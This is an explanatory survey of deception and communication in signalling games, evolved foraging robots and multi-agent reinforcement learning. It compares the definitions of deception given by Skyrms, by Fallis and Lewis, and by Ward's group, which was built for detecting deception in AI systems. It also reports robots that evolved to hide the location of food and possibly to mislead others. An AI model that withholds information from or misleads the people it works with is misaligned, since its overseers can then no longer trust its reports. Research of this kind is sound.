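A theory of deception has to distinguish several things that everyday language treats as the same. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning excludes the true state, regardless of the receiver's reaction or anyone's payoff. In the scout's game, "between 0 and 0.133" is true for every spot on the first stretch. If the players swapped the labels, every message could be a lie, but the parcels would still end up in the same places because a courier that knows the code isn't fooled by the labels.

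By this definition, an untrained agent's tokens are neither true nor false. But if pairs have long used token 0 for squares, a sender that sends 0 for a pentagon is lying in Sobel's sense, whether or not anyone believes it.

Withholding means saying something true but less than the whole truth. The scout withholds in all three of its messages, since it knows the exact spot. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a family of models in which senders can withhold by staying silent but cannot lie, because the receiver can verify what they say. Withholding may then fail. If sellers can prove their quality, the best seller will do so. Buyers then know that a silent seller isn't the best, so the second-best has a reason to prove its quality too, and so on down the quality ranking.

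A cue carries information, but nobody produces it in order to inform. An owl that finds mice by their rustling is using a cue. A mouse that treads softly deprives the owl of information without telling it anything false. An anglerfish's lure imitates a cue. Small fish approach things that wriggle because they are often food, though worms don't wriggle to inform fish. Biologists readily call the lure deceptive, even though it is not a lie in Sobel's sense, because wriggling has no accepted meaning. A definition of deception that covers such cases can't require a lie, and perhaps can't require an intention either.

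### Three definitions and one game

In the 2010 book *Signals*, Skyrms proposed a definition of deception that applies even to bacteria. A signal is misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that isn't the true one or lowers the probability of the true state. Deception is systematic misinformation that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Skyrms measures both against the payoff each would have had if the receiver had known the true state.

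Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal misleads the receiver and benefits the sender, but argue that his test for misleading is too broad. They say a signal misleads only if it moves the receiver's probabilities, taken as a whole, further from the truth. One standard way to measure this distance is to add up the squared differences between the probability of each state and its truth value, which is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others.

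Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues require intention for deception, but define it by behaviour so that it can apply to machines. According to the summary in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), a sender deceives if it intentionally causes the receiver's action and the receiver has a false belief that the sender does not share. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true and would act differently if it observed the statement to be false. A sender intends the receiver's action if it would be content to send the honest message if the action were guaranteed anyway.

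A variant of the shapes game shows how the three definitions differ. The receiver can name a shape, which earns 1 point if correct, or play safe by answering "not a pentagon", which earns 0.6 if true. The sender earns 1 whenever the receiver plays safe and 0 otherwise. Triangles and squares each come up 30% of the time and pentagons 40%, so without messages the receiver always names "pentagon" and averages 0.4.

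**A vague code.** The sender uses token 0 for triangles and squares and token 1 for pentagons. On getting a 0, the receiver plays safe, because a certain payoff of 0.6 is better than an even chance of 1. Suppose the shape is a square. Token 0 raises the receiver's probability of a triangle, which is false, from 30% to 50%. The sender earns more than if the receiver had known the shape, and the receiver earns less, so Skyrms's definition counts this as deception. But token 0 also raises the probability of a square by the same amount and rules out a pentagon. The sum of squared gaps falls from 0.74 to 0.50, so the receiver is closer to the truth and not misled in Fallis and Lewis's sense. It also has no false belief in Ward's sense, because its only relevant belief, that the shape is not a pentagon, is true.

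**A partly false code.** The sender now also sends token 0 for a quarter of the pentagons. One in seven 0s then stands for a pentagon, and playing safe is still the best reply. When the shape is one of those pentagons, the receiver's probability for the true shape drops from 40% to 14%, and the sum of squared gaps rises from 0.54 to 1.10. The receiver acts on the false belief that there is no pentagon, and the sender gains a point it would not have earned by staying silent. All three definitions count this as deception. The receiver still averages 0.66 over all rounds, so it is better off listening to the sender than ignoring it.

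**A constant message.** Suppose instead that 10% of shapes are pentagons, 45% are triangles and 45% are squares. The sender always sends token 0, and the receiver plays safe, though it would answer "pentagon" if it ever got token 1. When a pentagon comes up, token 0 has not changed any probability, so it is neither misinformation for Skyrms nor misleading for Fallis and Lewis. But it is deception under Ward's definition, because the receiver acts as though it had observed that there was no pentagon, and the sender avoids token 1 to keep it doing so.

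| Case | Skyrms | Fallis and Lewis | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague code, square shown | Deception | Not deception | Not deception |
| Partly false code, pentagon sent as 0 | Deception | Deception | Deception |
| Constant message, pentagon shown | Not deception | Not deception | Deception |

Fallis and Lewis have the stronger argument about the vague code. With it, the receiver gets 0.76 on average, nearly twice what it would get without any signal, and at worst the sender could have been more precise. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) raises the same objection to the games that Skyrms used to argue that a sender could deceive all the time. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, goes further, arguing that Skyrms's definition counts some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

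The constant message is harder to judge. Sahbane and colleagues give a similar example, in which a defender is strong 90% of the time and defends its position whether it is strong or weak. An attacker that sees it defend stays away, and under their definition a weak defender has deceived it. But the attacker still has the same 90% chance of facing a strong defender, so staying away was a sensible bet that turned out badly. Because the definition infers beliefs from actions, it can be applied to a system whose internal states nobody can interpret, but it also counts a receiver's unlucky bet as a false belief. Withholding seems a better name for what the defender does, although its motive is the same as a liar's.

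Mimicry is the most familiar case of this problem. Some predatory fireflies copy the mating flash of another species and eat the males that respond. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes what happens once the prey have adapted. If mates and predators send the same flash equally often, the flash no longer indicates which of them sent it. A male that has learned this isn't misled, because it correctly concludes that the flash comes from either a mate or a predator. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that such a signal isn't deceptive, even though it seems to be. In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they instead offer a new account of what a signal means, under which the mimic's flash does mislead.

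## Evolved robots and foraging simulations

Biologists have trouble testing what keeps animal signals honest, because they can't easily change how closely the members of a group are related, or whether selection acts on individuals or on whole groups. Experimenters who evolve robots can set both, switch the signal off for comparison, and rerun evolution from scratch.

*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) describes two earlier simulations, from the 1990s, in which offspring stayed near their parents. Stable communication evolved even though senders gained nothing directly by informing others. This suggested that kinship matters, but staying near parents affects more than which agents communicate with each other, so the simulations couldn't show that kinship was the cause.

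### Food, poison and a blue light

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues put ten robots in a square arena three metres across, with food and poison near opposite corners. Both sources glow red, and a robot can tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which is grey for food and black for poison. For each twentieth of a second in a one-minute trial, a robot gains a point if it is at the food and loses one if it is at the poison.

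Each robot also has a ring that can light up blue, which the others can see with their cameras. Lighting it carries no direct penalty. But only eight robots fit around the food, and they sometimes push each other away, so a robot that attracts others may lose its place.

A neural network with ten inputs controls each robot. One input detects food, one detects poison, and the other eight measure the amounts of red and blue in each quarter of the robot's view. The inputs connect directly to three outputs, which drive the two tracks and switch the blue light on or off. The genome encodes the strengths of the 30 connections in 240 bits, and each bit has a 1% chance of mutating when a genome is copied. The robots start with random genomes and don't learn during their lives, so any improvement comes from selection.

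Floreano and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment. Each group was either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the next generation came from either the best 200 of the 1,000 robots or all the robots in the best 20 of the 100 groups. They ran each version 20 times in a physics simulator, for 500 generations each time, and the evolved genomes later produced the same behaviour in real robots. As a baseline without signalling, they repeated everything with the blue lights disabled.

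| Group members | Selection copies | Signalling that evolved | Average score against silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best groups | Light marks food (12 runs) or poison (8 runs) | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Similar codes | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best groups | Similar codes | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Light mostly away from food | Lower |

According to Mitri, the three gains ranged from 7.1% to 16.7%, and the loss was 4.7%. Comparing each version with its own baseline matters because the versions also differed without signals. Unrelated robots under group selection had the lowest scores with the lights disabled, presumably because copying a whole group also copies its poor foragers.

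The pattern fits kin selection, the theory that a gene can spread by helping other carriers of the same gene. In a group of clones, a robot that lights up at the food may lose its place there, but the robots that benefit have the same genome. Under group selection, every robot in a successful group passes on its genome, including any that lost their place by signaling. When robots are unrelated and selected by individual score, a robot that loses its place is less likely to pass on its genome, and the robots it helps don't share that genome.

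Among clones under group selection, the food code scored about 30% higher than the poison code. A feeding robot can keep its light on all the time, and others can see it even when the crowd blocks the food's red glow. Yet none of the eight runs with a poison code switched in the last 200 generations. As in the partial-pooling trap, robots that changed only their signals or only their responses would have done worse. Four runs in the other two successful versions did switch from poison to food, but their poison codes were weaker to begin with. Robots that detected poison lit up only about 18% of the time in one version and 24% in the other, compared with 82% among clones under group selection.

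The unrelated robots under individual selection lit up mostly when they were far from the food, but in 17 of 20 runs they still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues called this a deceptive strategy and suggested that the attraction was left over from an earlier stage of evolution.

### Light that gave the food away

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested that suggestion. They first made every robot's blue light flash at random, on half the time, wherever the robot was. The flashes carried no message, but robots that were good at finding food gathered around it, so most of the blue light was near food. Within about ten generations, the robots evolved to approach blue light.

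Crowding can have a large effect. The paper under the food covers 2.4% of the arena, so if robots spend 30% of their time on it, they are about 17 times as dense there as elsewhere. If they light up equally often everywhere, the blue light is also about 17 times as dense there. To even out the light, a robot at the food would have to light up only a seventeenth as often as one elsewhere.

To measure the information in the light, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from most to least blue and counted how often the food lay in the quarter of each rank. Their index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in a quarter of any rank and 1 if it is always in the quarter of the same rank. A value of 0.12, for example, could mean that the food is in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

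They then let the use of the light evolve. The robots again began by flashing at random, and the index rose to a peak of 0.12 at generation 16. Other robots were now following the light to the food and crowding it, so robots that stayed dark there scored better. Light use fell, most of all near the food, and from about generation 50 robots were less likely to light up at the food than at the poison. The information dropped sharply but never reached zero, and the robots stayed slightly attracted to blue light until the end of the experiment.

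The researchers explain this by feedback between senders and receivers. When blue light is informative, robots follow it, so lighting up at the food hurts the sender. As the light becomes less informative, robots respond to it less, and the harm shrinks. Eventually selection against the light is only strong enough to balance the mutations that keep bringing it back. The direct evidence for this is modest. Selection against light at the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

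Mutation is also only a partial explanation. Cutting the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold after generation 250 reduced light use at the food from 12% of the time to 8%, but the amount of information did not change significantly. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better, so more of them gathered at the food, which offset the drop in light use.

Weak selection also left the robots very different from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up at the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time, so observing one robot reveals little about how the others signal. The average behaviour, however, stabilised after 50 to 100 generations. Conflict can instead keep behaviour changing. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes predator and prey robots that kept cycling through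 new ways to chase and escape.

### False signals and missing ones

A robot could keep others away from the food in two ways. It could send a false signal by lighting up at the poison, which would draw robots that trust blue light to the wrong corner. It could also suppress information by staying dark at the food, which would give the others fewer cues to its location. National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* blurred this distinction by using "deceive" in the headline of an article about robots becoming more secretive.

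Mitri concluded that the robots had not evolved to deceive each other and were concealing information. The thesis counts a signal as deceptive if receivers do worse than they would without perceiving it, and as merely unreliable if they do worse than they would with random signals. (This looks only at the receiver, unlike the definitions in the previous section.)

Most of the evidence supports concealment. The main change during evolution was that robots lit up less, especially at the food. They also stayed attracted to blue light for hundreds of generations, which is hard to explain if following it usually led them away from food. The information index alone isn't enough to decide this, because it would also be high if the food were always in the darkest quarter of the view.

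The 4.7% loss is harder to explain. The robots did worse than robots that had no signals at all, which by Mitri's own test suggests deception. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light, which scored close to zero. The other 97.7% did not score significantly below the best. But if 2.3% of robots score about zero instead of the average, the average falls by only about 2.3%, which is half the loss. Concealment still better describes what the robots mainly did, but these figures don't rule out that some of the light was misleading.

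### Kinship by degrees

Clones and strangers are the extremes of relatedness. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, tested five levels of relatedness in groups of eight robots. They ran each level 30 times and always selected robots individually. They defined relatedness as the chance that the robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. A group of three clones of one robot, three of another and two of a third has a relatedness of 0.25, because 14 of its 56 ordered pairs of robots are clones.

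Reliability, which they measured almost exactly like the information index, rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and so did foraging scores (0.64). In a control experiment, where robots could light up but not see blue light, relatedness had no significant effect on scores. This is good evidence that relatedness improved foraging through communication. Penalizing robots for using the light gave similar results. At zero relatedness, robots that could see the light scored lower than robots that couldn't, which repeated the earlier loss for unrelated robots in a somewhat different set-up.

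In these experiments, relatedness affected where the robots lit up but had no significant effect on how often. Groups that used the light more scored higher among clones (a correlation of 0.88) but lower among unrelated robots (−0.49). Biologists often use how frequently an animal signals as a measure of how reliable its signals are, which would have been a mistake here.

The main versions of these experiments differ only in relatedness and the level of selection, so there is strong evidence that these caused the differences in signalling. It is less clear how far the results extend to more capable agents. The robots can't recognise individuals, and their only memory is a trace of food or poison that fades within seconds. They therefore can't learn whose light to trust or ignore a robot that has misled them before, which rules out the remedies based on repetition and reputation. The conflict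 also depends on the size of the food source. If there had been room for all ten robots, a robot would have lost much less by lighting up.

Floreano and Keller also took part in all the follow-up studies described here, so a replication by another laboratory would add more than another variant from them. They report a similar result for a task without signals. Robots could push small tokens alone to earn a reward for themselves, or push large tokens together to earn one for the whole group. When both kinds were available, unrelated robots always specialised in the small ones.

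### Accidental cues when interests agree

The joint exploration problem affects evolution as well as learning. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* notes that selection may remove a signal or a response before the other appears. An accidental cue avoids this problem because it already carries information, so only the response has to evolve.

In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) simulated a sender and a receiver with a shared goal on a ring with a nest and five feeding sites, one of which held food. Only the sender could detect the food, and the two could communicate only in the nest. The pair's score depended on how long the receiver spent at the site with food. Pairs that communicated scored 47% on average, while the best strategies without communication found food about 20% of the time.

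The researchers expected senders to signal each site with a different signal strength, but the senders used timing instead. A sender that found food close to the nest returned sooner, so the time its signal started already carried information about the site. In all 40 populations, scores passed 20% around the time the signal's start first varied with the food's location, on average 1.4 generations after it did.

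When the researchers made every sender move at the same speed, timing carried no information, and codes based on signal strength evolved. These codes scored higher, at 51%, but took 42 times as many generations to pass 20%. So the accidental timing cue got communication started quickly, but populations then stayed with a somewhat worse code than they could have evolved.

### When news of food keeps a rival away

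*Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) models a situation in which a sign of food can keep competitors away, rather than attract them as it does in the robot arena. Two foragers start at a small food source that yields 1 point per step, unaware of a larger source some distance away. At each step, a forager moves at random with a fixed probability, its exploration rate, and otherwise goes to (or stays at) the best food it has found. If both are at the same source, they split its yield.

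In the main example, the larger source yields 2.1 points and is four steps away, and the foragers take into account rewards over roughly the next 5,000 steps.

| Behaviour | Joint payoff | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the small source | 5,000 | No |
| Both explore | 9,357 | Yes |
| One explores, one stays | 11,082 | Yes |
| With a cue: both explore until one finds the large source, then the other stays at the small one | 11,362 | Yes, the only one |

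When both explore, the small source often goes unused, and they split the large one whenever both are there. They would do better if one stayed at home. But when each forager adjusted its exploration rate in small steps for its own benefit, 83% of starting points led to both exploring.

With the cue, a forager learns when the other has reached the large source and can then change its exploration rate. Its best response is to stop exploring, because it has the small source to itself and would have to share the large one. This removes the equilibrium in which both explore throughout and raises the joint payoff by about 21%. The largest gain across all the distances and rewards that Wolfe and Plotkin tried was 20.9%, for this same example on a finer grid of exploration rates.

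The cue doesn't always help. If both foragers stay at home, neither reaches the large source, so there is nothing to signal. Sometimes both explore even though they would jointly do better if one stayed. The cue removed 45% to 100% of these bad equilibria when both foragers would gain from the change, depending on how far ahead they looked, but only 8% to 29% when one would lose.

The cue in this model is also automatic and always true, so a forager can neither withhold it nor fake it. A forager at the large source would often have no reason to withhold it, since it is better off if its rival stays at home. The robots, by contrast, had no second food source, so a robot that stayed away from the food got nothing, and signalling food could only draw more robots to it. Faking is more of a concern than withholding, because a forager might gain by announcing a discovery before making it, which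 would keep its rival at home while it searched. Wolfe and Plotkin leave open whether selection would favour signalling in the first place.

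## Measuring whether communication helps

We can test whether agents benefit from a communication channel by closing it and seeing whether their score falls. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) does this with two simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots that look for a patch of food in an arena one metre square. A robot can detect the food only by driving over it. Each robot can send a signal, and its partner perceives the direction it comes from. The two robots share a genome, and selection rewards only the time they spend at the food, so neither benefits from misleading the other.

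Three runs of evolution produced three different habits:

| What the robots evolved to do | Share of time at the food | Same robots, signal cut |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only at the food | 0.588 | 0.460 |
| Signal almost constantly, as a beacon | 0.600 | 0.103 |
| Never signal | 0.574 | 0.571 |

Cutting the signal lowered the beacon robots' score by more than four-fifths, but robots that never signalled did about as well as the beacon robots did with the signal intact. The beacon robots had evolved to search with a signal coming in and couldn't search without it. The drop therefore shows how much they had come to depend on the signal, rather than how much they gained from having it.

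### What a fair comparison needs

The silence baseline should therefore come from agents that learned without a working channel. Lowe and colleagues recommend this for neural networks too, because a network can fail when its inputs differ from its training inputs, even if the missing input carried no useful information.

Researchers still often take the shortcut of removing messages from agents that learned with them, instead of also training agents without messages. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes agents that each control some of the joints of one simulated body. The agents learned to predict the world using each other's messages, but in some runs they had to act without them. Reward did not drop for one way of dividing up a four-legged body, but it fell from 2,527 to 982 for HalfCheetah, a running body. The paper acknowledges that finding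 out whether the task needs messages would also require training agents without them.

For a fair comparison, silent agents also need networks as large as those of the communicating agents. Pina, Artaud and colleagues (2024) examined in *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* whether larger networks alone could make up for the lack of a channel. They concluded that communication is not always necessary, and that its benefit can't be judged without considering network size.

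The receiver must also have no other way to get the information. Many researchers test communication on a set of battles from the video game StarCraft. *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication* (2024) points out that agents can win many of these battles knowing only which unit they control and how much time has passed. A channel that doesn't improve results in these battles may still be useful in other tasks.

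Comparing two communication channels does not show whether communicating helps. In *SANEmerg*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two agents to match a mobile network's radio resources to what its users are doing. Their method reached about 96% accuracy at 250 bits per second, while an earlier method peaked at about 76% and needed nearly 750. All four schemes they compared send messages, so the results show that one code is more efficient than another, but not how well the agents would do without messages.

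A channel may also fail to help because of a fault in training. Pina and colleagues show that this easily happens when each agent has its own network for writing messages. If an agent learns only from what it observes and the messages it receives, training never adjusts the network that writes its messages. They fix this by also feeding each agent its own message.

### Messages that track behaviour but change nothing

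Lowe and colleagues examined what agents send and how they respond. In their games, two agents with partly overlapping interests each choose one of two, four or eight actions. Both agents can see tables that give each agent's reward for every pair of choices. Before acting, each sends the other one message from a vocabulary slightly larger than the number of actions.

When the reward tables stayed the same every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate, since they could adapt to each other's habits instead. Lowe and colleagues then drew new random rewards every round, which made the other agent's next move harder to predict, and the messages began to look meaningful.

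The evidence for this was speaker consistency, a measure of how much an agent's message reveals about its own next action. Over many rounds, let p(a, m) be the share of rounds in which the agent sends message m and then takes action a, and let p(a) and p(m) be the shares for each separately. Then:

speaker consistency = Σ p(a, m) ln [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

The sum runs over all actions and messages. It is 0 if messages and actions are unrelated. If an agent takes two actions equally often and its message always indicates which one it will take, the sum is ln 2, or about 0.69.

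In the games with two actions, speaker consistency was 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The agents could no longer learn anything from each other's messages, yet speaker consistency was still 0.20 and the average reward fell only from 1.43 to 1.42.

The messages correlated with the actions because each agent used the same internal layers to choose both. These layers had learned to separate situations that call for different actions, so almost any message computed from them would correlate with the action. Speaker consistency was 0.17 even when the researchers never trained the message output, and it fell to 0.03 when they gave each agent a separate network for messages.

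The agents had little reason to listen to each other's messages. Lowe and colleagues trained another network to predict an agent's action, and it did about as well without that agent's message as with it. The reward tables, which both agents could see, already contained most of the information needed to predict the action.

Detecting whether one agent listens to another requires an intervention. Counting how often one agent's message coincides with the other's action can miss listening. Suppose one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other always makes the best reply. Because the rewards change every round, the best reply to "I will take action 1" is sometimes action 1 and sometimes action 2. Averaged over rounds, the message and the reply look unrelated, although the second agent relies on every message.

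Causal influence of communication avoids this by working within a single round. The experimenter keeps the receiver's other inputs fixed, gives it each possible message in turn, and records the probability that the receiver takes each action. The formula is the same as before, except that a is now the receiver's action and p(a, m) is the probability that the sender would send m, multiplied by the probability that the receiver takes a after getting m. The experimenter then averages the result over many rounds.

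The published values are easy to misread because their minimum, which indicates no influence, is the logarithm of the number of messages, not zero. With two actions and four messages, the average was 1.408, only slightly above the minimum of 1.386. The value was within 2% of the minimum in 89% of these games and in 99.9% of games with eight actions.

The measure can also miss a receiver's dependence on messages. In the shapes game, a trained sender that sees a square sends token 0 almost every time. If the formula weights tokens by the sender's probabilities, the other two hardly count, and the value is near zero even if the receiver would follow any token it got. Weighting all three tokens equally fixes this, and a receiver that always follows the token then scores ln 3, or about 1.10. The finding that the agents ignored each other doesn't depend on the weighting, since scrambling the messages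 made no difference to their rewards.

### Three tasks at two bits

*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) reports one of the most careful comparisons so far. In each of its three simulated control tasks, a hidden variable has one of four possible values, which the sender sees and the receiver doesn't. At every decision, the sender may send one of four symbols (two bits), just enough to name the value.

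The experiment had four conditions, with 25 training runs for each. In the first, an engineered sender follows a script that names the hidden value. In the second, a sender has the same four symbols but must learn to use them through reinforcement learning. The third sender has a channel with no limit on its messages, and the fourth has no channel. The receiver has to learn in every condition. Because the engineered and learned senders both have two bits of bandwidth, a performance gap between them can't be due to two bits being too few.

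The tasks differ in how strongly the agents' bodies affect each other. In the uncoupled task, an aerial observer sees which sector holds the goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there. In the partly coupled task, two robot arms carry a bar to a target that only one of them can see. The arm that can't see the target also gets no information about the bar's position or its partner's hand. In the rigidly coupled task, two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles, so each can feel where the other is going.

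| Task | Silence | Learned code | Engineered code | Unlimited channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (uncoupled) | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Two arms (partly coupled) | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Two humanoids (rigidly coupled) | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The silent vehicles' score of zero exaggerates how much the channel helps, because they learned to stand still and a vehicle can do better than that without messages. Chauhan and Bera therefore wrote a controller that picks a sector and drives to its centre. It has time to reach only one of the four sectors, and it succeeded in 24.2% of trials, about what guessing would give. Compared with this baseline, the learned code raises the success rate by 74 percentage points instead of 98.

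For the humanoids, no communication channel did better than silence. Chauhan and Bera attribute this to the handles, which already carry the information. That is plausible, but silence also scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement. A harder version of the task, or a measure such as the time taken, might show a small benefit from communication.

They also argue that researchers who split one simulated body among several agents are studying a setting where communication can't help, because the agents are rigidly connected. The HalfCheetah result doesn't easily fit this claim, since those agents also shared one body and lost more than half their reward without messages. Part of that loss may have occurred because the agents had learned with messages that were then removed, as with the beacon robots, but one pair of humanoids isn't enough evidence for the general claim.

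The engineered code beat silence by 0.441, so a useful two-bit code exists. The learned code beat silence by only 0.068, which could easily be chance (p = 0.40). Chauhan and Bera put the learned code's advantage at no more than 0.202, with 95% confidence. These differences are averages over runs, most of which either succeeded nearly always or did poorly. Learning with a channel added only a few runs to the successful group.

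RIAL, a different learning method that treats sending a message as another action to learn by trial and error, did better. It scored 0.691 with the arms, which clearly beat silence but was 0.245 below the engineered code. So reinforcement learning can find part of a useful code here, and the failure of Chauhan and Bera's own method doesn't show that learning fails in general.

It's less clear why learning succeeded with the vehicle and mostly failed with the arms. The arms could already succeed half the time without a code, so they may have had little reason to learn one, like receivers in Lewis games that do well by guessing. The arms also had to learn to carry a bar together while working out what the symbols meant.

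### Starting with a trained listener

Chauhan and Bera considered three explanations for the arms' poor result. The channel might be unable to represent a good code, training might fail to discover one, or training might discover one and then lose it. To tell these apart, they started new runs from the final state of the runs with an engineered sender. The receiver had already learned to act on symbols, but the sender had never learned to produce any.

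With this warm start, the learned code scored 0.857 instead of 0.562. When runs with the same random seed were compared, 16 of the 25 improved, 7 tied and 2 got worse. The learned code still scored 0.079 below the engineered code, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The channel can evidently represent a good code, and the code survives further training. Chauhan and Bera conclude by elimination that the difficulty is in discovering such a code, which is consistent with the joint exploration problem described earlier.

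Besides changing the listener, though, the warm start gave the new runs both arms' motor skills and the network that estimates future reward during training. Including the 15 million steps that produced the starting point, the new runs trained for 30 million steps, twice as many as the runs they were compared with. Chauhan and Bera say that these advantages inflate the gain of 0.295, but that their argument by elimination doesn't depend on the size of the gain.

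The elimination leaves out a fourth possibility, that agents find a code easily enough once they can handle the bar and struggle only when they have to learn both together. Starting runs from the final state of the *silent* agents would help test this, since those agents have motor skills and extra training but no habit of listening. If those runs also reached about 0.86, the trained listener would matter much less than it seems.

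The measured gain also changed as runs were added, from 0.372 after 12 runs to 0.272 after 16 and 0.295 after 25. Short training can mislead even more. One channel scored 0.38 early on, which looked like complete failure, but reached 0.98 by 13 million steps.

### Codes that only one pair can read

In the vehicle task, where learning worked, Chauhan and Bera paired each observer with vehicles from the other 24 runs, for 600 combinations. Success fell from 0.980 in self-play to 0.144 in cross-play. Driving to a sector at random would succeed more often (0.242), so a vehicle would do better to ignore an observer from another run.

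The best single translation found for each pair recovered only about 17% of the lost success, which brings the score to roughly 0.29. A scrambled translation, which should have recovered nothing, recovered nearly 9%. Translation would have recovered all of the lost success if the codes had differed only in which symbol stands for which sector, as perfect codes do in a Lewis game.

The symbols carry about as much information about the direction the vehicle has to steer as about the sector, and a little about the distance to the goal. Someone who knew one run's code could read the correct sector from a symbol 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. Using the same code to read another run's symbols gave the correct sector 27.1% of the time, and translation raised this only to 41.6%.

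Chauhan and Bera also prove that, under certain conditions, the best codes differ only by relabelling, although the relabelling may change with the context. Their attempt to test this on the vehicles failed because most trials ended early. Of the four contexts, one had an average of only about nine observations from which to estimate a translation, and another had about two. It is well established that these learned codes are mutually unintelligible, but the theorem remains untested outside small examples that Chauhan and Bera could compute exactly.

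All these results come from one family of learning algorithms. Chauhan and Bera tried a variant that trains both agents with a shared estimate of future reward, but in 11 runs the learned code did no better with the arms, at 0.531. The three tasks also run in the same simulator, and they differ in bodies and goals as well as coupling. Chauhan and Bera hid the bar from one arm to isolate the effect of coupling within a single task, but they didn't measure how the arms perform when both can see it. That comparison would test their main claim more directly than the contrast between vehicles, arms and humanoids.

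### The price of a message

Those three tasks don't penalize messages. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) gives a general way to include a penalty. The team's total reward is a reward for acting plus a reward for communicating, and the communication reward is never above zero. A message can then increase the total reward only by changing what agents believe and do afterwards.

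When sending messages carries no penalty, agents tend to send them all the time. In *Over-communicate no more*, Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022) trained a speaker that sees a whole maze to guide a listener that sees at most three squares ahead. The shortest route takes nine moves and passes two junctions. Without a penalty, the speaker sent a message at every step, including in corridors where the listener could only go straight on.

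A fixed penalty for each message made learning harder, and very few pairs learned to solve the maze reliably. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, so nine messages at 0.1 each would cancel nearly all of the reward. More importantly, the penalty applies before the listener understands any messages, so the speaker learns to stay silent before messages can help. When the penalty instead increased gradually after a pair had succeeded, most pairs learned the task but still sent nearly as many messages as before.

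The best results came from making the listener wait one step in place to get a message. Listeners then asked for help an average of 2.06 times per trip, mostly at the junctions, and reached the goal as reliably as when messages carried no penalty. In some other mazes they took slightly longer routes than necessary. The delay may work better because the listener decides when a message is worth having, and it can learn this from its own progress through the maze.

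Agents can still learn to communicate when each message carries a penalty. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a hunting task in which agents without communication succeeded 14% of the time. With a penalty of 0.001 per message, the best team succeeded more than 80% of the time while sending messages on a quarter of the steps. Some teams with a larger penalty communicated a few times per trial and succeeded 30% of the time.

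Dropping some messages can help agents even when there is no penalty for sending them. In a network-routing task, *Learning Agent Communication under Limited Bandwidth by Message Pruning* (2019) found that removing fewer than 30% of messages raised the reward, because some messages were mostly noise. Removing 79% lowered the reward by only 14%.

Measures of information and influence can be poor guides to whether communication helps. A misleading message can score high on causal influence because it changes what the receiver does, while making the team worse off. *MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a message's value as the team's expected reward when the message arrives, minus its expected reward when the other agents have to choose their actions without it. The method first trains a team that can communicate freely, then teaches it to stop sending low-value messages.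 This removed 80% to 90% of communication while performance stayed comparable to that of leading methods.

Values defined in this way can't be summed to get the value of several messages together. If two agents send the same warning, removing either warning alone changes nothing, so each appears worthless, but removing both could be disastrous. Zuo and colleagues argue that their training procedure tends to keep exactly one of the two.

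What a sender with limited bandwidth should leave out depends on what the receiver can do with the rest. Chauhan and Bera prove that an optimal message carries what matters for the receiver's choice of action, which may be much less than the sender sees. In a small example they solved exactly, a code designed to describe the situation as accurately as possible lost 47% of the value of communicating. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) reports that a method designed for short messages did best at 10% and 25% of full bandwidth, but the older and simpler CommNet did slightly better at 75% and above.

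Chen and colleagues describe several ways for agents to decide when to speak. Some learn a gate that opens or closes their own channel, some share a scheduler that picks who may speak at each step, and some send a message only when their surroundings change significantly.

### When a channel is worth having

A channel has value only if the sender knows something useful that the receiver can't find out by itself soon enough. When Montes-Gonzalez gave the e-pucks a compass that pointed to the food, they spent 93% of their time at the food, and signalling had died out by generation 90. This was a single run, but the result is expected.

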